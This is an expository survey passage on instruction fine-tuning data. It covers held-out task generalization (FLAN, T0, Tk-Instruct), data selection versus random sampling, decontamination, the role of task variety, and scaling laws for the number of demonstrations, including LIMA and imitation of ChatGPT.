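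OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on two collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. They used their reward model to choose the best version from each run. Both chosen versions had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times as many as in the contractors' dataset. Human raters then compared the models' responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully written prefix, but worse than the model trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Against that model, FLAN won 29.8% of comparisons and T0 won 26.8% (each ±2 points).

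Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Research datasets favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. It is also hard for research datasets to cover the variety of what people ask for.

The comparison favored the contractors' data in some ways. Some of the prompts used to train the model on that data came from the same platform as the test prompts, and the raters were from the team that wrote its demonstrations. The result shows that training prompts should match the intended use, but not that research datasets are poor training data in general. Ouyang and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of data. Tülu 3 did this, with 89,982 prompts from a later version of FLAN alongside the 100,000 from WildChat.

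### Filtering

Developers can check some responses automatically. If a math problem has a known answer, a teacher model can write several solutions and a program can keep those that reach it. This is called rejection sampling, and Lambert lists it as a stage in the training of DeepSeek's R1. For code, the program can run tests. A solution can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Poems and career advice have no answer key, so developers often ask another model to grade them.

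Removing duplicates is simpler, though projects define duplicates differently. InstructGPT's rule was based on shared openings and Self-Instruct's on overlapping words, while other projects remove only exact copies.

Test questions also have to come out, because a model that has trained on them can score well from memory. The Tülu 3 developers found test questions in several popular open datasets and released cleaned versions. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes three ways of searching with their software:

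- Exact matching finds a test question copied word for word.
- N-gram matching looks for shared runs of tokens, five at a time in this case, and flags an example if they cover enough of the test question.
- Embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags examples whose numbers are close to those of a test question. This can find paraphrases.

The Olmo 3 developers ran a similar search on their midtraining data and found entire test or validation sets, often with template text inserted between the original fields. FLAN was one of the main sources. They removed the matches, including more than 60,000 examples related to DROP, a reading test, and DROP scores fell noticeably. Some of that fall may have come from losing legitimate training material, because the developers removed the benchmark's training questions as well as its test questions. Contamination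 did not always raise scores. The data had contained all of GSM8K, yet the model did better on it after the cleaning. *Olmo 3* attributes this to a difference in format between the leaked copies and the test.

Developers also try to cover many topics. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how a dataset's coverage and depth affect fine-tuning. They placed about 2 million instructions on a two-dimensional map according to meaning, divided the map into a 500 by 500 grid and measured a dataset's coverage by counting the squares it occupied. They measured depth by how much fine-tuning reduced the loss on an example, adjusted for the example's length and the number of skills it required. When they fine-tuned a model on each of 36 datasets of 20,000 examples, coverage and depth together explained over 70% of the variation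 in loss on held-out examples.

Every dataset was the same size, so the differences had to come from the contents. However, the held-out examples came from the same collection as the training data, so wider coverage would make the training data more similar to them. Lower loss also does not guarantee better responses, as seen in InstructGPT's 16 epochs of training.

### Whether selection beats random choice

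Many researchers have proposed automatic methods for picking the best demonstrations from a large pool. They often cite the good results from LIMA's small dataset. Most of these methods were first tested on small pools and have done poorly on large ones.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested methods in which a model scores the data without outside help, using one collection of about a million examples and another of over 440,000 conversations. Almost none of the methods clearly beat a random sample. Variety mattered more than the quality of individual examples, and methods that looked only at quality worked especially poorly on data from many sources. Choosing longer examples took little computation and improved results fairly reliably, especially for weaker base models. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, also found that selection often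 failed to beat random choice, and that it could use more resources than training on the full dataset.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples chosen from a pool of 5.8 million. The table gives average scores on seven tests. A balanced random sample draws equally from each source in the pool. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text.

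| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RDS+ | 50.9 |
| Mixture chosen by people (Tülu 2) | 49.5 |
| Similarity to target tasks, GTR embeddings | 48.0 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 |
| Similarity to target tasks, NV embeddings | 45.3 |
| Random, unbalanced | 44.5 |
| Medium perplexity | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 35.7 |

The IFD result shows that selecting examples by a plausible score can make a model worse at some tasks. IFD compares the model's loss on a response with and without the instruction, and selects examples where the instruction helps least, on the theory that these are the hardest to follow. The model trained on these examples scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.2 of a model trained on a balanced random sample. But on SQuAD, a reading test, it scored 17.0, while the random-sample model scored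 87.9. Ranking every example by one number tends to select many of the same type, losing the variety that a random sample keeps.

RDS+, the best method, starts with a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the tasks the model should be good at. It runs the base model on these and on every candidate example, averages the model's internal values for each text and compares the averages. It then cycles through the target tasks, adding the closest remaining candidate for each. The extra computation was worthwhile only when RDS+ selected about 326,000 examples or more.

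RDS+ also had an advantage over the random samples, because its target examples came from the same kinds of test that Ivison and colleagues used to score it. When they instead used questions from Arena Hard, a separate set of difficult user requests, the average was still 50.4. With a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the Tülu 3 pool, RDS+ beat balanced random selection only when it had examples of the tests. It scored 76.1 with those examples and 67.3 with only Arena Hard questions, while balanced random selection scored 74.7. The official Tülu 3 mixture scored 73.3, although its developers had also chosen it for skills that these seven tests do not measure, such as safety.

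Results from 2026 are mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* scored 62,562 reasoning examples for how well structured they were and kept the top 15,607. It had predicted that these would beat a random sample of the same size by more than 2 points. The model scored 69.5 when trained on the selected examples and 69.0 when trained on the random ones, a difference well within the noise. Training on all the examples also gave 69.5.

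In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples. Their method breaks each conversation down into a small number of learned concepts and gives priority to examples with concepts that the selection has not yet covered well. It also weights examples by a quality score and sets quotas for length, because the scoring model rates short examples higher. On Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method beat random selection by 3.0, 2.6 and 4.3 points. ZIP, which favors sets of examples that are hard to compress, did worse than random selection on all three models.

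The 4.3-point gain on the largest model probably overstates the benefit. The random sample scored 70.4 on GSM8K there, while every other subset scored above 80, so the random run may have been unlucky. The smaller gains of about 3 points required modest computation. Selection took 7 hours and 22 minutes on a single Nvidia B200 chip, about a fifth of the time the closest competing method needed. Nearly all of that time went to computing embeddings and quality scores, which developers can reuse for later selections.

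## How training on some tasks carries over to others

Users make many more kinds of requests than any set of demonstrations covers, so instruction fine-tuning has to carry over to kinds that aren't in the training data. Good answers to the kinds of requests a model was trained on don't show that this happens. For example, a model fine-tuned on thousands of translations will probably translate new sentences well, but it may not have learned to follow other instructions.

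### Holding out a kind of task

Researchers usually test for this by removing a whole kind of task from the training data and fine-tuning the model on everything else. They then give the model a written instruction for the missing task, with no worked examples, which they call zero-shot testing. If the fine-tuned model does better than the base model, it must have learned something that applies beyond the tasks it was trained on.

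The result depends on how researchers group tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted the 62 datasets behind FLAN into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one statement follows from another. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from any of its clusters, so they fine-tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested. When they tested NLI, they also left paraphrase detection out of the training data, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one implies the other. They acknowledge that the clusters are still partly subjective.

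Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that pretraining may well have included a task that was held out from fine-tuning. For example, many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which can serve as training data for question answering. Testing on held-out tasks therefore shows whether practice with other instructions helps a model do a task from a description alone, but it cannot show that the model has mastered something entirely new.

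Most of these tests also use research datasets with known answers. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, call this task-centric evaluation and contrast it with human-centric evaluation, which judges responses to open-ended requests. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, models trained on FLAN's data did well on held-out research tasks, but did worse on OpenAI customers' prompts than models trained on contractors' demonstrations.

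### FLAN's results

Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by having the model write a movie review instead of judging whether one was positive. For classification tasks, the prompt listed the permitted answers.

With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use whichever template scored best on separate development data. GPT-3 was also pretrained differently, so comparing FLAN with its own base model better isolates the effect of fine-tuning. The FLAN scores below are averages over templates.

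| Held-out test | Base model, no examples | Base model, 3 to 5 examples | FLAN, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 (NLI) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| ANLI round 2 (NLI) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| WebNLG (data to text) | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 |

The ANLI scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 33.3. The other scores measure how closely the output's wording matches human-written reference texts.

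In translation, fine-tuning on other tasks helped the base model about as much as putting five examples in the prompt. The base model could already translate but needed a clearer sign that it should. On ANLI, examples did not help, but fine-tuning added 4 to 8 points, so it did more there than replace the examples. On WebNLG, where the task is to write sentences that express a set of facts, FLAN with only an instruction did much worse than the base model with three examples, probably because the instruction doesn't fully convey the expected form of the output. When FLAN had examples too, it scored 68.5.

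Fine-tuning did little for tasks that resembled text completion. On seven tests of common sense and coreference (working out what a word such as "it" refers to), FLAN beat its base model on only three. In many of these tests, the model has to finish a sentence or passage, which pretraining already teaches it to do. Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely redundant in such cases.

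### What the gains depended on

Wei and colleagues then ran three ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one ingredient to see how much it matters.

The researchers varied the number of task clusters used for training from one to seven, while holding out NLI, common sense and question answering from memory. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so adding clusters made the training more varied but not longer. The researchers always added the clusters in the same order, largest first, so the experiment can't show which clusters helped most.

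Another ablation removed the instructions. One model was trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." Another was trained on inputs labeled only with the names of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks, so training on many tasks without instructions was not enough to match it. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model trained on bare inputs, because it had to be tested with instructions, a format it had never trained on. Without them, nothing would have indicated which task to do.

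The last ablation varied model size. Instruction fine-tuning clearly improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

### T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

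Webson and colleagues published T0 about a month after FLAN, using a similar method on a much smaller model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) then used T5 models to test the approach with many more tasks. Their collection has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, contributed by 88 people, and the resulting model is called Tk-Instruct.

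| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 11 billion | 11 billion |
| Training data | 62 datasets, minus the held-out cluster | 39 datasets | 757 tasks |
| Held out | One cluster at a time | Four kinds of task at once | 119 tasks |
| Prompt at test time | Instruction | Instruction | Definition and two examples |

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth as many parameters. The exceptions, HellaSwag and Winogrande, were again completion-style tests. Removing the instructions from HellaSwag raised T0's score from 33.7 to 57.9, which supports Wei and colleagues' explanation, but removing them from Winogrande made little difference. T0's test was less strict than FLAN's in one respect, because T0 was trained on paraphrase detection while NLI was held out.

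Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 ROUGE-L on its held-out English tasks, compared with 45.0 for the original GPT-3 and 52.1 for InstructGPT. A T5 model trained directly on the test tasks reached 74.3. Every prompt included two examples, so the result doesn't show the effect of instructions alone. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 54.3 with the examples but 45.0 when trained and tested with definitions only.

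Like FLAN, this smaller model needed instructions in its training. When Wang, Mishra and colleagues replaced the definitions in training with short task labels, it scored 33.3 on held-out tasks with definitions and 21.2 with labels.

All three projects found that more training tasks helped. T0's median score rose on all five datasets in the comparison when the researchers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, and again when they increased it to 55. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised Tk-Instruct's score by about the same number of points, up to 757 tasks. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping at about 64 per task.

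The projects had different results on model size. T0 improved on its base model at both 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and Tk-Instruct's scores rose steadily with size, with no threshold like FLAN's. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-Large, with roughly 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model after training on 128.

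### Whether small models can benefit

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still presents FLAN's result for small models along with the capacity explanation, but the result does not hold for small models in general.

Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest counterexample in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*. They fine-tuned BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and tested it on held-out NLI, coreference and sentence completion. Fine-tuning improved the scores even at 560 million parameters, and larger models improved more. Training on English tasks alone also improved performance on held-out tasks in other languages.

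Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tested the capacity explanation more directly by training five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 tasks. They measured carry-over with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The smallest model, with under 100 million parameters, scored best before reaching the full set of tasks, while the other four scored best with all 1,836. On tasks in the training data, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less for larger models. Tasks do seem to compete for capacity in a small model, but 40 tasks should not exhaust the capacity of one with 8 billion parameters. MMLU is an easier test of carry-over than FLAN's, because the training data included other question-answering tasks.

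Several differences could explain why FLAN's small models got worse:

- **Pretraining.** T5 learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text, and a separate part of the network, the encoder, reads the whole instruction before the model starts to answer. FLAN's base model only predicted the next token. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, compared these designs using T0's training data. Next-token models did best before fine-tuning, but T5's design did best afterwards. This can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOM is also a next-token model.
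- **Prompts.** T0's prompts came from 36 contributors, who had encouragement to be creative, and varied more in length and style than FLAN's. BLOOM trained on an extended version of the same collection. Webson and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the conflict with FLAN.
- **Amount of training.** BLOOM's fine-tuning used 13 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as FLAN's. If small models failed because their training tasks filled them up, this much training should have made the problem worse.
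- **The starting score.** BLOOM scored close to chance on the held-out tasks before fine-tuning, so it had little to lose. Wei and colleagues tested their base model with prompts that OpenAI had tuned for GPT-3. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that such prompts get better results from untuned models than T0's prompts do.

The choice of test tasks probably mattered too. FLAN's size comparison included completion-style tests, where instructions add little, and questions about facts, where forgetting can lower the score. Daras and colleagues found with Qwen3 that a model can lose factual recall while getting better at following instructions. A similar loss in FLAN's small models could have hidden such an improvement. None of these experiments changes one factor at a time on a small next-token model, so the cause remains uncertain, but capacity looks like one of the weaker explanations.

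### More tasks or more variety

The number of tasks in a collection is a crude measure of its variety. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on several collections and compared the MMLU scores. The model scored 41.4 after training on the original FLAN data, which has 62 datasets, but only 35.6 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has over 1,500 tasks. Many of those tasks are similar. *ADAPT* (2025) lists 394 translation tasks in the collection, about a quarter of the total.

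The rigid format of Super-NaturalInstructions may also have hurt transfer, since a model can generalize to a new kind of task and still do poorly when the task is stated in an unfamiliar way. Every task in the dataset has the same layout, with labeled fields for the definition, the input and the output. Sutawika and colleagues blame this layout for the poor results of a multilingual Tk-Instruct on more natural prompts. The problem also occurs in reverse. T0, which was trained on natural prompts, scored 32.3 on the Super-NaturalInstructions test, barely above the 30.2 of an untuned T5.

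Training on varied prompts helps models perform tasks they weren't trained on. T0 did better on 8 of 11 held-out datasets when it trained on an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one, and on 7 of the 11 its scores depended less on the wording. Longpre and colleagues found that adding reversed tasks, in which the input and output are swapped, was especially valuable. Leaving them out lowered their model's MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7. Including some prompts with worked examples also improved the model's performance on prompts without them.

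*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) gives a likely reason. If every training example has the same instruction, a model can learn the task while ignoring the instruction. The researchers trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and General Points, an arithmetic card game. Varying the prompts during training greatly improved results on new versions of the instructions. Keeping the model close to its base version also helped, but less.

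More recent experiments try to separate variety from quantity by holding one fixed. *Only-IF* (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 20,000 examples and changed only the mixture. With code alone, the average score on coding tests was 65.4. Replacing 1,000 code examples with general instructions and another 1,000 with written-out reasoning raised it to 68.5. Replacing 4,000, again split evenly, raised it only to 67.7. Some unrelated data therefore improved the model's coding, but the benefit was limited because that data replaced code examples.

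For agents that use software tools, *DIVE* (2026) increased the number of training examples from 12,000 to 48,000 while keeping the same kind of research task and the same search and browsing tools. The extra data didn't make up for the lack of variety. On most tests with unfamiliar tasks or tools, the agent could fall even further behind models with more varied training.

A robotics experiment varied the mix of tasks while holding the amount of training data fixed. *π0.7* (2026), which describes a general-purpose model for controlling robots, compared two versions of the model, each trained without 20% of the data. One version lost a random 20%, and the other lost the 20% with the greatest variety of tasks. The second did significantly worse on short tasks that neither had trained on. Physical tasks differ a good deal from written ones, but this experiment separates variety from quantity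 better than adding datasets does, since that usually changes both.

Most of this work varies the instructions. *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of controlling variety, including one based on the words used in the responses. More variety in either instructions or responses improved performance, but variety in the responses correlated more strongly with performance, and maximizing it gave the best result. This fits the training procedure, since the loss usually covers only response tokens.

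### Why variety helps, and when it doesn't

Small synthetic problems let researchers see what changes during training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on families of simple tasks such as fitting a line to a set of points. Models trained on few distinct tasks treated every new problem as one they had already seen, while models trained on enough distinct tasks used a general method that also worked on new ones. Memorizing tasks reduces the loss effectively when there are only a handful, but it becomes less practical as their number grows.

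*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes a similar setting mathematically. A model trained on varied tasks first learns the structure they share, after which it learns their differences much faster. Under the paper's assumptions, this lets the model handle problems that had zero probability of appearing in training. In both papers the model infers the task from examples in the prompt, so the results explain carry-over from written instructions only by analogy.

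The shared structure matters, because adding unrelated or unhelpful tasks may not improve performance. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) studied models trained with rewards to reason about functions. One training set had only functions that can give the same output for different inputs. The other also had functions that pair each output with exactly one input. In the main run, training on the second set led to 25.2% correct answers on problems of a different length, compared with 6.0% for the first. To check whether variety alone explained the gain, the researchers added more functions of the first type until both sets had the same number. Performance did not improve, and they concluded that the extra functions had diluted what the model could learn from the original ones.

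## How performance grows with the number of demonstrations

Studies of how many demonstrations a model needs seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things. Some researchers find that a thousand good examples are enough and that adding more does nothing, while others find scores still rising at ten thousand examples, or at a million. A model learns the form of a good response from very few examples, and form strongly influences anyone who compares two responses side by side. Accuracy on hard tasks grows more slowly, and measuring it requires questions with known answers.

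### A thousand examples

The best-known case for small datasets is *LIMA*. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. The prompts varied widely, but the responses had a similar style.

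Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of the prompts, Claude's for 46%, Bard's for 58% and text-davinci-003's for 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the request, including 25 they rated excellent.

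Alpaca's demonstrations differed from LIMA's in quality as well as number, so Zhou and colleagues tested quantity separately. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the average grade stayed flat. In a comparison using 2,000 examples each, filtering the answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point.

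A small number of the right examples could still make a large difference. LIMA's training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with formatting requirements, such as a product page with set headings, greatly improved its responses to requests for other structured documents.

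Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often leads to a weak response. LIMA's training set included only 13 safety-related demonstrations, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

### Scores on tests with known answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, each set covering one kind of task, and tested them on new problems of that kind. The tests covered grade-school math (GSM8K), coding, instructions with explicit constraints (IFEval) and questions that take two steps to answer. Three of the training sets had fewer than 10,000 examples: 7,500 for math, 5,000 for one of the two instruction-following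 sets and 2,700 for two-step questions.

Scores rose with the amount of data, and a power law fitted them closely:

P = a · D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent and D is the number of examples. The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each model and task. A larger b means slower growth, because doubling the data multiplies the score by

P(2D) / P(D) = 2^(1/b)

If a model's score grows as the tenth root of the number of demonstrations, doubling the demonstrations multiplies the score by about 1.07, so a score of 40 becomes about 43. Doubling the score would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many demonstrations.

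The table gives some of the fitted values and the relative gains calculated from them. Dolly and Conifer are alternative training sets, compared on the same instruction-following test.

| Task | Model | a | b | Gain from 2× data | Gain from 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral 7B | 8.14 | 4.97 | 15% | 59% |
| Math | Llama 3 8B | 19.47 | 7.66 | 9% | 35% |
| Two-step questions | Llama 3 8B | 11.54 | 7.77 | 9% | 34% |
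| Instructions (Conifer) | Llama 3 8B | 31.06 | 11.90 | 6% | 21% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | Llama 3 8B | 30.94 | 21.12 | 3% | 12% |
| Coding | Llama 3 8B | 27.14 | 23.43 | 3% | 10% |

For Llama 3 8B and 1,000 math problems, the formula gives a score of 48.0, close to the measured 46.5. The two instruction-following rows show that the benefit of more data depends heavily on its content. Doubling the Conifer data helped nearly twice as much as doubling the Dolly data. Conifer's prompts list many constraints, as IFEval's do, while Dolly's are ordinary questions such as how to start running.

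Slow growth alone does not explain LIMA's flat result. Using 16 times as much data would raise a score by 14% even at the Dolly rate, and by 44% at Llama 3 8B's math rate. Either the 7-billion-parameter model learned very little from Stack Exchange answers after the first sample, or the helpfulness grades did not measure what it learned.

A power law in accuracy can't continue forever, because D^(1/b) grows without limit and accuracy stops at 100%. For Llama 3 70B on math, the researchers fitted a = 32.07 and b = 9.07. The formula gives 86% with 7,500 examples and 100% with about 30,000, so actual accuracy must fall below the formula's prediction before then. The formula also gives a score of zero for a model with no fine-tuning, although base models get some answers right.

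Between these limits, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, because each fit uses only a few dataset sizes and a power law looks almost the same as a logarithm when b is large. With either curve, each further gain of a few points over this range requires multiplying the amount of data.

### Errors of form and errors of reasoning

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers from Llama 3 8B and 70B to find out what the models had learned from the extra examples. Each demonstration broke a problem into smaller questions, answered them and then gave the final result in a set place. GPT-4o checked separately whether each wrong answer departed from this layout and whether it contained a reasoning mistake. For math, it also checked the arithmetic.

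Format errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full training set. After 100 examples, even the wrong answers were laid out correctly, so someone who glanced at them could easily conclude that the model had learned the task.

The researchers also report that the 8B model's total number of mistakes correlated more strongly with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 for math) than with format errors (0.93). This adds little, because the analysis covers only four levels of training and both r² values are high. The separate error counts are better evidence.

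*LORE* (2025) also found that a model needed less data to learn the required format than to reach its best score on the task, which was judging whether an online shop's search results match a query. The developers increased the training data in steps of 10%. With 20% of the data, the model used the required format more than 98% of the time, while its task score kept improving until about 60% of the data was used.

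### What preference judgments miss

Raghavendra and colleagues then directly compared the two kinds of measurement. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of a specific task. They scored both models on that task, then had GPT-4o choose between the two models' responses using the prompt from the LIMA study.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model |
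|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On math, the model trained on LIMA's data solved fewer than a third as many problems as the task-trained model, yet won 84.4% of the comparisons. The task-trained model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher, so it must have been the only one to solve at least 31.8% of the problems. The LIMA model failed to win only 15.6% of the comparisons, so on at least 16% of all the problems, GPT-4o preferred an answer that the benchmark counted as wrong to one that it counted as right.

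Style is probably the reason. The task-trained model wrote in GSM8K's terse layout, while the LIMA model explained its answers like a chatbot. The judging prompt contains the question and the two answers but no answer key, so a judge that does not work through the problem can compare little except style. On two-step questions, GPT-4o favored the more accurate model, so preference judgments can agree with accuracy, but readers cannot tell from a win rate alone when they do.

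LIMA's own test of data quantity has the same weakness. ChatGPT graded the answers on a six-point scale, and its instructions defined the grades by relevance, clarity, detail and organization, without mentioning correctness. The highest grade required an easy-to-follow layout with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model trained on 16 times as much data could therefore have become more accurate without earning a better grade.

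### More imitation data or a better base model

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its responses. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, along with smaller sets of ChatGPT responses. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

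Crowd workers compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal or better. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving these ratings. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic knowledge, it improved scores little and sometimes lowered them. Using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores.

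The style of the responses moved steadily towards ChatGPT's. For prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after 20 million tokens of imitation data and 81% after 150 million, almost matching the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. An authoritative tone took less training. GPT-4 judged 99% of responses authoritative after 20 million tokens, up from 57%. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

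Training on a narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modeled on Natural Questions, a test on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Some of this gain may not reflect new knowledge. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one, usually a name or a date, so learning to chat can lower a model's score because of wording, while practice in giving short answers can raise it. Automatic test scores can therefore also reflect the form of an answer rather than the model's ability, though here the chatbot style lowers the score.

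Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. The evidence supports this for the kind of broad conversation data they used. But the comparison between base models overstates the effect of size, because GPT-2 is also older than LLaMA and was pretrained on different data.

### A joint law for data and model size

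Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, put numbers on this trade-off. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them for translation and summarization, with up to 25 million examples. The following law fitted the results:

L(X, D) = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

L measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the reference text, so lower is better. X is the size of the model, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and A, E, α and β are constants fitted for each task. More data or a larger model can bring L closer to E but never below it, whereas a power law in accuracy would eventually exceed 100%.

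Because X and D multiply each other, doubling the data removes the same fraction of the remaining excess, L − E, whatever the size of the model. For English–German translation with full fine-tuning, β is 0.15 and α is 0.52. Doubling the data multiplies the excess by 2^(−0.15), or 0.90, and doubling the model multiplies it by 2^(−0.52), or 0.70. Matching one doubling of the model with data alone would take 2^(0.52/0.15), or about 11, times as many examples. The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

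| Task | Cut in excess from 2× data | Cut in excess from 2× model size | Data needed to match 2× model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 10% | 30% | 11× |
| English–Chinese translation | 9% | 21% | 5.4× |
| Summarization | 6% | 15% | 6.8× |

More data helped even less with low-rank adapters, where β was between 0.025 and 0.081. At the lower value, doubling the data removes less than 2% of the excess. Zhang and colleagues suggest adapters or similar methods when only a few thousand examples are available, and full fine-tuning when there are millions.

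They also replaced model size with the amount of pretraining data in the same formula. The exponent for pretraining data was smaller, at 0.21 for English–German, so a larger model helped fine-tuning more than additional pretraining data did.

The law describes fine-tuning for one task at a time, and Zhang and colleagues caution that it may not hold for open-ended requests. They fitted the effect of model size on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For English–Chinese translation, the law predicted the 16-billion-parameter model's results poorly, partly because that model's pretraining had been unstable. The general finding agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' fits, in which Llama 3 70B scores higher on math after 100 examples (about 53%) than Llama 3 8B does after 1,000 (about 47%).

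### Long reasoning demonstrations

In 2025 the same dispute resumed over reasoning. The new demonstrations were long worked solutions, often written by a teacher model, that include trying an approach, checking it and correcting mistakes. Researchers mostly tested the trained models on AIME, a US high-school math competition that has two 15-problem papers a year.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems with solutions. They started from tens of millions of problems, removed those that a small math model could solve in a few attempts, and kept those that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME, compared with 6.5% for earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data. Ye and colleagues argue that so few examples can be enough if the model gained the necessary knowledge in pretraining and the solutions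 show it how to reason at length. However, the older datasets contained different problems and solutions, so the comparison is better evidence about the kind of demonstration than about the number.

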